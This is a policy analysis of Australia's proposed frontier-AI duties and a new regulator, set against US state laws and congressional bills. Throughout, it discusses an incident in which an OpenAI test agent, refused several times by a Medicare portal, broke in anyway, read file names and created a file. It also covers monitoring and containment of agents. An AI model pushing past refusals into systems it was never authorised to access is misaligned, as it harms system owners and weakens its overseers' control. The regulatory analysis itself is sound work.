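Encouraging developers to work in Australia could help investigators. If OpenAI had run the evaluation in Sydney, police with a warrant could have obtained its records, and investigators could have questioned staff in the same city. But a local office would not have stopped the agent or made OpenAI notice it sooner.

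### Recommendations 3 and 4: deadlines and protection for those who report

Recommendation 3 is that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This would cover cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct that an AI system's developer or user did not intend. The recommendation doesn't specify a deadline, and EconoTimes pointed out that the published review creates no new duty. Albanese was firmer on the day the review was released. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government said it would make companies report immediately when their models go rogue. Ministers planned six duties for frontier developers, including this one, and a regulator to enforce them.

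The effect of a reporting deadline depends on when it starts to run. If a law had required OpenAI to report the incident within 72 hours of identifying it, and if it did so on 12 August, Services Australia would have received the email by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The agent's entry would still have gone unnoticed for 54 days. Counting from the incident itself would press companies to monitor their agents more closely, but it could also penalise a careful company for an event it had no way of knowing about. A separate duty to monitor agents during testing would address late detection more directly.

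The law also needs a threshold for reporting. An agent that renames the wrong file on a test computer has misbehaved in the sense of recommendation 3, and developers run agents billions of times. If they had to report all misbehaviour, the few serious cases would be hard to find. A sensible minimum would be to require a report whenever an agent enters, or tries to enter, someone else's system without permission.

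Recommendation 4 covers near misses as well as incidents. The agent's failed attempt to get non-public health data was a near miss that caused no loss, but the same agent broke into the Medicare portal soon afterwards. A company that quickly detected and reported the failed attempt could have prompted a warning to other agencies.

Companies may hesitate to volunteer such reports if a regulator can use them as evidence. The review therefore suggested protections for AI developers and others who disclose incidents, "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Laws passed in 2024 created these for cyber attacks. When a business voluntarily tells ASD or the National Cyber Security Coordinator about an attack on its systems, officials can use the information to help it recover and to warn others, but they can't use it to build a civil or regulatory case against the business. A regulator can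 still act on evidence it gets elsewhere.

Those rules protect victims, whereas in the Medicare case OpenAI's own agent had caused the incident. Under an unchanged copy of those rules, OpenAI could have sent the same late, incomplete email and prevented a regulator from using it in a case about the break-in. The protection would also be awkward for a government agency that received such an email, because the email might be its only evidence of what had happened inside the company.

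A more useful rule would vary the protection with the kind of report. Companies could get strong protection for reporting near misses, which outsiders are unlikely to find out about otherwise, and weaker protection for reporting break-ins, which they would have to disclose anyway. The protection could also depend on how quickly they report. HeadTopics reported that companies that report promptly would probably receive some protection from penalties, but the government had not settled the details.

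### Recommendation 8: criminal penalties and failure to prevent harm

Under recommendation 8, the Attorney-General's Department would consult the Australian Federal Police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies on reforming the criminal law. The review gave two options, which the government could combine.

One is criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". These would support the planned duties on AI companies, for example by making it a crime to deliberately hide a serious incident from the regulator. They would have no effect until Parliament created those duties.

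The other is a standalone "failure to prevent" offence. It would apply when an AI model does something harmful and its developer had not taken "reasonable steps" to stop this. Prosecutors would not need to prove that anybody intended the harm. Proving intent is the main obstacle in the Medicare case. Burke said the reason for the offence was that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

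Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been guilty if an employee, contractor or other associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The review's wording for AI does not settle whether the prosecution or the developer would bear the burden of proof on precautions. If prosecutors had to show that a developer's precautions were unreasonable, they would need records and expertise that mostly belong to the developer. Reversing the burden, as the bribery law does, would make the developer produce that evidence.

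The Medicare case shows how difficult the other terms could be to apply. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI gave a model with reduced safeguards access to the open internet and took weeks to notice the result. OpenAI could reply that the break-in happened before the Hugging Face incident, when the danger was less obvious. They would also dispute whether reading file names and creating a test file counted as "harmful conduct". Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June incident, which prompted the offence, would have breached the proposed laws.

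The offence could also be too broad because it applies to developing a model. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what people do with modified copies. If a bank runs an agent on OpenAI's model with careless instructions, the bank may be better placed than OpenAI to prevent a break-in. A law would need to make businesses that run agents responsible for their own part, or excuse developers for harm they could not reasonably prevent.

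The proposal also gives Walsh less than he asked for. It would punish companies, and unless the final law also covers executives, the penalty would probably be another fine.

### Guidance on testing AI agents

On 12 November, two days after ministers announced these plans, ASD published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance covers organisations that test the hacking ability of AI models and agents or build them into their cyber defences. It concentrates on tests in which an agent can run code, use tools or credentials, or reach a network, and on tests with reduced safeguards. ASD recommends that organisations:

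- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access;
- limit its permissions, and give it credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke;
- test emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems;
- fix vulnerabilities and use what they learn from incidents to improve later tests.

ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This is good advice for tests like CAISI's, where evaluators remove safeguards on purpose, so something outside the model has to contain it.

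The Medicare incident fits the guidance less well. OpenAI was not testing hacking ability, so a team running a similar research evaluation might not think the advice applied to it. Some of the measures would also have done little. Short-lived credentials don't stop an agent that gets in without any, and a shutdown procedure works only if somebody notices the problem in time. A list of approved websites might have included the Medicare portal, since it was a sensible place to look for medicine statistics.

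Limits on what the agent could do at each website would have been more useful. A control outside the model could have let the agent read pages and submit ordinary searches but blocked other kinds of request, or stopped it for human review after a refusal. Either measure would have made some research tasks slower or impossible, and the guidance gives ASD no power to make a developer accept that. An American company that ignored the guidance would face no penalty in Australia.

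## October to December 2026: the proposed regulator and its six duties

The Australian Parliament had begun its own inquiry into AI before the Medicare break-in became public. In August 2026 it set up the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from the government, the opposition and the crossbench. Jo Briskey, a Labor MP, chaired it, and Jonno Duniam, a senator from the opposition Liberal Party, was her deputy.

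### The committee's letter

On 12 October, Briskey and Duniam signed a letter to Albanese with the committee's early advice. Xinhua reported that they recommended placing independent experts inside the leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Developers that deploy models or agents in Australia would also have to track incidents and report them to the government by clear deadlines, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The committee also called for monitoring the risk that people will use AI to develop biological weapons.

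OpenAI and Anthropic had already accepted the case for a reporting law. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the committee that when the company learned of the Medicare break-in, it was "trying to come up with a standard to apply". He wanted society's representatives to make more of these decisions, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

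David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the prime minister's office had checked a copy of the letter before the committee sent it. AAP's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports that the news agency's reporter saw the marked-up copy, on which a senior adviser had made several suggestions and written "fine" beside some passages. Pocock said he was worried that the committee's work was serving "a political purpose". Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was working independently.

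The marked copy shows that the adviser commented on a draft, but not whether the committee changed it in response. The government later described its own plans as "aligned with" the committee's early recommendations, and Piper Alderman found that each of the six duties ministers announced reflects a recommendation in the letter. If the adviser helped write those recommendations, the match is weaker evidence that the committee independently supported the duties. But Duniam had no obvious reason to sign the government's wording, and Briskey said members had reached consensus on the letter even though they did not all agree on the overall approach.

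### A regulator with a technical adviser

On 10 November, the government released the rapid review's 18 recommendations and announced that it would legislate duties for frontier AI companies through the Australian AI Standards. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". The government did not set the size of the penalties, name a starting date or publish a draft law.

Accounts differ on who would evaluate the models. Officials said the Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age. Reuters described the assessments as part of the regulator's work. According to the law firm Piper Alderman, the Institute would provide technical expertise and the regulator would enforce the rules.

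This division of work will affect what companies are willing to share. If the Institute tests models on the regulator's behalf, an embarrassing result could become evidence in a penalty case. A legal power to demand results would make up for some of the lost goodwill, but companies may then hand over only what the law requires.

### Which companies the duties would cover

The duties would apply to all frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia". Piper Alderman listed computing power, model capability and revenue as possible ways to define a frontier company.

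Revenue is the easiest of these to check, but a revenue threshold could miss a small developer with a dangerous model or one that gives its models away. Capability is closest to the danger, but somebody has to test a model to learn whether it passes a capability threshold, and the developer might refuse the test by arguing that the law did not yet apply to it. A computing-power threshold avoids this problem because a developer can count its training operations, but the count doesn't show what the finished model can do. Parliament could use computing power or revenue to decide which companies must accept testing, and then use the test results to decide which models need the strictest controls.

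The word "operate" is also undefined. OpenAI sells services to Australians, so it would presumably be covered. Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download the weights of Kimi K3, so an Australian could run the model without dealing with the company. If that doesn't count as operating in Australia, the law would not cover some of the models that criminals can most easily modify.

### Security controls and serious risks

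Under the first duty, companies would have to maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment. A developer would have to protect its model's weights from theft and might also have to keep its own agents out of other people's systems. Covering development is important because the agent in the Medicare case was an experimental model under internal evaluation. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet improperly. The government hasn't said what level of control would be enough.

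Chetan Arora, who works on requirements for AI agents at Monash University, thinks the plan lacks limits on what agents may do. He called the break-in a permissions failure, because OpenAI gave an agent a vague goal and no condition for stopping. In the university's *Monash experts* (2026), he proposed that companies document what each deployed agent may do alone, what needs a person's approval and what it must never do. An agent denied access would have to stop and report back.

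A rule like this addresses the cause of the incident more directly than a reporting duty. AWP's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht* reports that the portal refused the agent several times before the agent got in, so a hard stop at the first refusal would have prevented the break-in. Arora wrote his rule for deployed agents, and it would have to cover agents in testing too to apply to the Medicare case. It would also make agents less useful, because websites often turn away automated visitors for harmless reasons. Limiting the rule to explicit refusals of access would reduce this problem.

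The second duty is to identify and manage serious risks. A developer would have to work out which grave harms its model could contribute to, test for them and reduce them. "Serious risk" has no definition yet. The committee's concern about biological weapons suggests that they would count, but it is less clear whether the duty would cover a model that leads many lonely users to depend on it, or one that often cheats on its tasks. It is also unclear what "manage" requires if a risk remains after a company has done what it can. The 2024 guardrails also did not name a result that would oblige a developer to withhold a model.

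### Independent evaluation and incident notices

Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models. Marles argued that AI companies need better risk management and that independent assessment is important, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Much of what the public knows about incidents still comes from the companies. For example, Anthropic's head of safeguards, David Orr, told the committee that the company had searched its records after the Hugging Face incident and found no breaches of Australian government systems, a finding that no Australian agency had the power to check.

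The government has not decided when an evaluation would happen, how much access the evaluators would get or what would follow from a bad result. Piper Alderman also noted the companies' concerns about access to proprietary models and commercially sensitive information. Under a weak version of this duty, a company could comply by giving testers the interface its customers use, a week after release. A strong version could require access to unreleased models with reduced safeguards, which CAISI gets under its voluntary agreements.

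Companies would also have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly". A law could make a short deadline workable by requiring a brief warning first and a full report later. OpenAI spent 29 days checking the facts before it emailed Services Australia. Under a two-stage rule, it could have named the affected portal within a day or two, and the agency could have taken the portal offline while the investigation continued.

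Even if the reporting deadline ran from when a company identified an incident, the law would have to specify whose knowledge counts. Kwon told the committee that Altman had not known about the break-in when he met Marles in early September, although others at the company had. If the deadline ran only from when senior executives found out, a company could delay its report by being slow to tell them. A better rule would start the deadline when any employee responsible for security or safety identifies the incident.

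The law would also have to say whether it covers incidents abroad. An agent might break into a Canadian government website but not an Australian one. The Australian government would want to know if the same model, or a later version, was in use in Australia, but a duty limited to incidents with Australian victims would not require a report. The law should also name an official recipient for reports, since OpenAI's warning went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day.

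### Published frameworks and changing standards

The fifth duty would require every frontier company to maintain and publish a safety and security framework, a document in which the company explains what dangers it tests for, what it will do if it finds them and who decides. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish such documents.

Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. The announcement does not specify what a framework must contain or whether a company would commit an offence by breaking its own. If it would, and the law set no minimum content, a company that promised to delay a dangerous release could be penalised for breaking that promise, while a competitor that promised only to "consider appropriate measures" would be safe. Requiring minimum contents would remove that reason to write vaguely.

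The sixth duty, to respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes, partly addresses Ayres's worry that an AI law could be out of date within a year. Parliament could put the general duties in the Act and leave technical requirements to rules that a minister or the regulator can change. Either house can usually overturn such rules, so Parliament would keep some control. The government has not said who would write the updates or how long companies would have to comply. A frontier developer might be able to switch off a risky feature within days but need months to change how it trains a model.

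### Embedded evaluators

The committee's final report, "Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way", was out by 24 November, before its end-of-month deadline. It makes 46 recommendations on frontier models, data centres, copyright, work and government services. The committee also wants a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and more money for the Institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

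The committee's most detailed proposal for independent evaluation is to embed evaluators in AI labs with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. These evaluators could question engineers and find out whether staff ignored a warning, which no test of a finished model would show.

Two companies made similar arrangements voluntarily that autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with four organisations. The committee's letter came three days before Anthropic's announcement, but the dates alone don't show that either influenced the other.

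| | Committee's proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Independent experts | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like, covering a lab's systems and activities | Employee-like; Anthropic's other evaluators get less | An agreed scope for each organisation |
| Reports | Findings and incidents go to the government | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
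| Legal force | Would depend on new legislation | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement |

Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits METR's access but not its power, since a bank can't choose its government examiners or end their access, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company agreed to it.

The right to redact would have mattered in the Medicare case. A developer has good reason to remove details of an unrepaired flaw from a public report, since criminals could use them, but Services Australia needed those details. Any Australian law should therefore let evaluators privately warn the affected organisation and the government without the developer's permission, even if it lets the developer redact the published report.

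Embedded evaluators probably would not have found the break-in during the 54 days when OpenAI had no record of it. OpenAI found it by searching billions of runs, too many for a handful of people to read. Evaluators could have helped after 12 August, by which time the security team had documented the incident. An evaluator who saw that record and could contact the Australian government might have shortened the delay by up to 29 days. Under OpenAI's agreements, access to such records would depend on the assessor's agreed scope.

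### Labs that train abroad

According to Piper Alderman, the committee suggested that a lab that trains its models abroad could satisfy these requirements by working with the network of safety institutes and similar bodies. An American company would then not have to host a separate Australian team. The approach also fits the May agreement, in which DSIT and its Australian counterparts promised to share insights on AI capabilities.

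No lab currently trains frontier models in Australia, so the proposed alternative, a foreign evaluation, would be the normal way to comply, at least at first. Its quality would depend on what foreign institutes test and share. CAISI mostly measures dangerous capabilities, and its findings on unreleased American models usually stay private. An American lab might therefore satisfy the requirement with a test whose results no Australian official could read. Parliament could address both problems by accepting a foreign evaluation only if the Institute received the results and the evaluation covered how the model behaves as well as what it can do.

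The committee also kept its October recommendation that Australian agencies get early access to models where frontier training occurs in Australia. ASD could then use a new model to look for flaws before attackers had it. Information Age reported that in October the government had to take down several websites for urgent patching after security researchers used AI to find vulnerabilities in a popular programming language. But under the recommendation, ASD would get no early access until a company trained a frontier model in Australia. Making early access a condition of selling to Australians would take effect sooner, though a company or the American government could more easily refuse it.

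The licensing system for large data centres in recommendation 25 might give the government longer-lasting influence over the companies than planning approval does, because a licence could carry conditions that continue after construction. The committee proposed the system to enforce standards on power, water and location, so model testing would be an addition to its plan. It did not say who would need a licence or who would issue it.

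### Protection for compulsory reports

The committee's proposed limited-use protections go further than the existing rules for cyber attacks, which cover information that businesses volunteer. Its final report recommends barring regulators from applying penalties based on information that companies must give certain authorities about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate on their own and impose penalties where appropriate.

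Protecting compulsory reports is reasonable, because a company that must supply evidence against itself is likely to write as little as possible. But the protection should not excuse late reporting. If OpenAI had taken 29 days to send a notice due in two, the regulator should have been able to use its date to show that it was late, even if it could not use the contents to prove that OpenAI's controls were inadequate.

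If an embedded evaluator finds the same break-in in the company's records and tells the regulator, the law would have to say whether that counts as independent evidence. If it does, the protection would do little for a company with evaluators on site. If it doesn't, a company could avoid penalties for an incident by reporting it before the evaluators do. On 10 November, ministers did not say whether the new regime would include limited-use protections.

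### Pocock's dissent and the copyright dispute

The committee's majority wants to make it easier for Australian creators to get paid when a company uses their work to train models in Australia. Companies would have to negotiate a commercial deal with rights holders who are clearly identifiable and accessible. But the majority did not expressly recommend that AI companies get permission before training on copyright material.

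In his dissenting report, Pocock argues that the companies should have to seek permission. He opposes opt-out models and recommends leaving copyright law unchanged for three years while the government enforces existing protections. Kate Gilchrist, a legal executive at the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, told the October hearings that "we cannot scour the internet" to opt out on every site that carries the broadcaster's work.

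Pocock's proposal does more than the majority's version to protect creators who don't know that a company wants their work, but it could set back security policy. OpenAI says it can't build a training centre under the current law, so if the law doesn't change for three years, ASD could gain no early access under the committee's condition in that time. OpenAI may be wrong, because companies can already buy licences. If it would come to Australia anyway, Pocock's pause wouldn't affect ASD's access.

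The two sides also need evidence of what a model was trained on. The majority suggested that developers could "disclose, summarise or keep auditable records" of their data. A novelist could search a full disclosure for her books, but a summary might show only that the data included fiction. Auditable records would help her only if someone with access checked them for her.

### Skilled testers, fines and investment

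Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked about the trained professionals needed to test models: "Where are those people in the plan?" The committee's recommendation of more funding for the Institute partly addresses his question.

The numbers support Ralson's concern. Five companies have testing agreements with CAISI. If Australia embedded six evaluators at each, matching the size of METR's team at Anthropic, it would need 30. At A$250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost A$7.5 million a year, or about 85 per cent of the Institute's average yearly budget over the next three years. The government could instead rely on outside organisations such as METR, and ask companies to pay. The law would then need to stop a company from picking the least demanding evaluator.

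Toby Walsh's objection that fines barely hurt such rich companies depends partly on how Parliament sets them. Piper Alderman noted that the government has not decided whether the penalties would apply to directors or senior officers. The Privacy Act is a precedent for fines that grow with the size of a company. For a serious breach, a court can fine a company up to A$50 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If the court can't work out the benefit, 30 per cent of the company's Australian turnover for the relevant period replaces the three-times figure.

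A company with A$300 million in Australian sales over that period could therefore face a penalty of up to A$90 million, a large part of its local income but only about 0.4 per cent of the A$21.6 billion that Anthropic discussed investing. A fine based on Australian sales would probably matter more to a company's Australian managers than to its head office in California. The power to delay a release or suspend a service in Australia might matter more than a fine, but none of the six duties would give the regulator that power.

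Geoff Webb, also of Monash University, argued that the government should make the creators and deployers of AI systems legally responsible for what their systems do. The committee took a step in this direction by calling for accountability when AI agents do tasks that people or companies would otherwise do. Clear liability would add something the regulator can't provide, because a fine paid to the government wouldn't compensate a business whose records an agent had deleted.

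Others worry that the rules could cost too much. Albanese shared that worry in July, but in November he argued that the industry needs "social licence", or public acceptance, for Australia to benefit from it. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome reporting laws. This is evidence that a reporting duty won't drive them away, but it isn't evidence about the other five duties. Both companies were also awaiting approval for large data centres, which gave them a reason to sound cooperative.

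Embedded evaluation would probably be a smaller change for those two companies than for their competitors, since they have already opened their offices to outsiders. A company with no such agreement might delay its products in Australia or withhold them altogether. The government has published no estimate of that risk.

The Australian Academy of Science made a different criticism of the final report. In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, it said the committee had recognised the need for public computing infrastructure without showing how to pay for it. It proposed a levy of 2.5 per cent on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud providers and data centre operators. Such a levy could also pay for evaluators, but the Academy wants the money for research computing. A charge on revenue would also add to the costs that might deter investors.

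### The legislative timetable

The timing of the legislation has been uncertain. In October, UA.News, citing ABC News, reported that the government had aimed to introduce it by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027. *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that Albanese said on 10 November that the government was still writing the bills and would include the regulator in them. Reuters reported that the government planned to introduce the bills in 2027, and AWP expected it to do so early that year.

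The committee's recommendations are not law either, as Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* noted, and the government has to decide which to adopt. On 2 December Piper Alderman wrote that any reforms had to go through further legislative and regulatory processes. Even if Parliament passes the bills quickly, the regulator will need staff, and companies will probably get time to prepare.

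## December 2026: the Australian proposals compared with United States testing and law

American law already contains versions of several duties that Australian ministers announced in November 2026. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers, and members of Congress have written three bills that go further. CAISI, the federal testing office, works separately from these laws and bills, under voluntary agreements. Australia could therefore follow US practice by copying the federal testers, copying the states or waiting for Congress to legislate, and each choice would produce a different system.

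### The six questions applied to three systems

| Question | CAISI's voluntary testing | State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Australia's proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Five American developers with agreements, and foreign models that CAISI can download | Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above US$500 million in annual revenue | Frontier AI companies that "wish to operate in Australia", with no threshold yet |
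| What do the testers examine? | Mostly dangerous capabilities, and sometimes safeguards | The states run no tests. Developers assess their own models, and from 2028 auditors in Illinois check whether large developers follow the rules | Undecided |
| When does it happen? | Before release, and sometimes afterwards | Developers publish a report by the release date. Large ones also send regular summaries of the risks from internal use | Undecided, though the security duty covers development as well as deployment |
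| What access do testers get? | Unreleased models, often with weaker safeguards | Officials get documents, and Illinois auditors can see unredacted ones | Undecided, though a parliamentary committee wants access like an employee's |
| What legal force does it have? | None | Statutes, with penalties of up to US$1 million for a first violation | A planned statute with "significant penalties" |
| What follows a bad result? | Private feedback to the developer | Nothing automatic, but a court can penalise a large developer that breaks its own safety framework | Ministers have announced no power to delay or stop a release |

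CAISI's staff have close access to the models but no power over the companies. US state officials can seek penalties in court, but they depend on companies' own reports. The Australian plan would combine a right to evaluate models with penalties for refusing. It will be stricter than anything now in force in the United States if Parliament gives the evaluators access as good as CAISI's. If they get only the version of a model that customers use, they will have a legal right to less access than CAISI gets by agreement.

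### Three state laws with one template

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, set out the core rules that New York and Illinois later adopted. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* amended the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to match. Illinois became the third state to adopt the rules with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

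All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had revenue of more than US$500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

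| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
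| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum civil penalty | US$1 million per violation | US$1 million for the first violation, then US$3 million | US$1 million for the first violation, then US$3 million |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |

Albanese called Australia "the first mover in this space" on 10 November, Boston 25 News reported. California's law had been in force for ten months by then and already covered two of Australia's six duties: publishing a framework and reporting incidents. The state laws also touch on security controls and serious risks, because they require the framework to explain how the company protects unreleased model weights and when it judges a model too dangerous.

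California's framework rules show how Australia could specify its own fifth duty. The California law lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, and a developer that breaks a published promise violates the law. But the law sets no minimum standard for most of the subjects. For example, a developer must describe how it "approaches" using third parties for testing, so a company that hardly uses them might comply by stating that.

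Illinois goes further and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditors check whether the company followed the framework rules, so a company could pass even if no outsider had tested its model for hacking ability.

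Two features of New York's law would help Australia. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it files a statement naming three people whom officials can contact. It must also pay a share of the cost of the office that enforces the law. A similar charge in Australia would ease the Institute's shortage of money without drawing on the federal budget.

The wording of New York's RAISE Act could also help define "operate in Australia". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that California's SB 53 has no territorial limit, while the RAISE Act covers only models with some connection to New York. Under the amended text, a model must be "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, and deploying includes making a model available for others to copy or modify. A similar Australian definition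 could therefore cover a Chinese developer that lets Australians download its weights, although collecting a penalty would still be hard.

California's legislators expected the computing threshold to go out of date. From 1 January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must review it every year and recommend changes.

### Three bills before Congress

No federal statute does what the state laws do. By August 2026 the only AI bill the current Congress had passed dealt with deepfakes and "revenge porn", according to the law firm Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Three proposals on frontier AI were under consideration by 4 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

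Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act from a 269-page draft. The original bill was introduced on 23 July and went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the July text, which also used the threshold of 10^26 operations but sorted developers by both revenue and spending. A "very large" developer had more than US$5 billion in revenue and at least US$10 billion in AI development spending, measured over three years. These developers would have to hire a government-licensed private assessor, called an independent verification organisation, and give it access to unredacted records at any time.

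If the assessor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend a model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. The developer could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. Penalties could reach US$10 million a day for breaking such an order and US$1 million a day for most other violations.

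The July bill would have made these orders the only way for a federal agency to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That would matter to Australian customers, who lost access to Anthropic's models in June under an export control order that was not based on a published test. A rule requiring written reasons and time limits would make a shutdown easier to predict, although Australians would have no right to be heard.

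Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring government approval before a company could release an advanced model. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, it relies on independent verification organisations for testing. Schiff gave his reasoning in October, when he said that competition between companies and countries made voluntary safeguards hard to maintain, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A company that delays a release for safety falls behind competitors that don't, so each has a reason to hurry unless a rule applies to all of them.

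The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

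Of the American proposals, this bill most resembles the Australian committee's plan for embedded evaluators, and its liability rule would closely fit the Medicare case. It would also let CAISI limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, a power that nobody in the Australian government has proposed. But the bill has only one Republican backer, and Hashim and colleagues point out that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028. Any American model test that Australia could rely on throughout 2027 would therefore probably be voluntary.

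### The Medicare incident under American deadlines

OpenAI had a record of the Medicare break-in by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day rule would have required one by 27 August.

Those dates could change depending on when each state's reporting period starts. In California, it starts when the developer *discovers* an incident. OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days validating the facts, so it could argue that it discovered an incident only when it had finished checking. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief. Further investigation there would not postpone the deadline, and the developer can amend its report later.

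But a deadline matters only if the incident is reportable, and the Medicare incident almost certainly wasn't. Only California's law was in force that August, and all three states use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It has four parts:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury. In the Medicare case nobody touched OpenAI's weights.
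2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The laws reserve "catastrophic" for a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than US$1 billion in damage. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed causes, but the agent's break-in came nowhere near either figure.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI may have lost control of its agent in some sense, but the agent hurt nobody.
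4. A frontier model deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The controls that the agent bypassed belonged to Services Australia, and there is no public evidence that it deceived OpenAI.

Public accounts of the break-in also leave it unclear whether the experimental model used enough computing power to count as a frontier model. If it did not, the four-part test would not apply.

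Amendments to SB 53 narrowed certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This keeps trivial reports away from officials, but it also excludes near misses, which Australia's rapid review called for companies to report.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a broader definition, which listed "loss of control" with no condition about injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, noted that three of the bill's four triggers required no harm and that the reporting deadline was 72 hours. Under that text, OpenAI might have had to report by 15 August. The company could have replied that it was able to stop the agent at any time and had not noticed what the agent was doing. A court might then have had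 to decide whether that counts as losing control.

The penalties would also have differed. SB 53 allows a penalty of up to US$1 million for a late report, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the US$500 million threshold. The July bill allowed up to US$1 million per violation per day. If a court had counted each of the 26 days, the maximum would have been US$26 million.

Developers would also have reported any reportable incident to a US state government rather than to Australia's. California's developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. SB 53 does not mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. The state's annual summary is anonymised. New York's office can send reports to "other governmental entities", which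 could perhaps include an Australian agency, but New York would decide whether to send them.

If Australia copied the definition along with the 72-hour deadline, its law could therefore miss another case like the Medicare break-in. Walayat Hussain of the Australian Catholic University suggested a better trigger to The Straits Times. He would require companies to give notice within 72 hours whenever one of their models enters a government system without permission, and he wants them to keep logs of what the agent accessed. His rule as worded would have covered the Medicare break-in, though it would need extending to private hospitals and businesses. The deadline would be familiar in Australia, where firms must already disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, according to TimesLIVE.

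### The case for convergence

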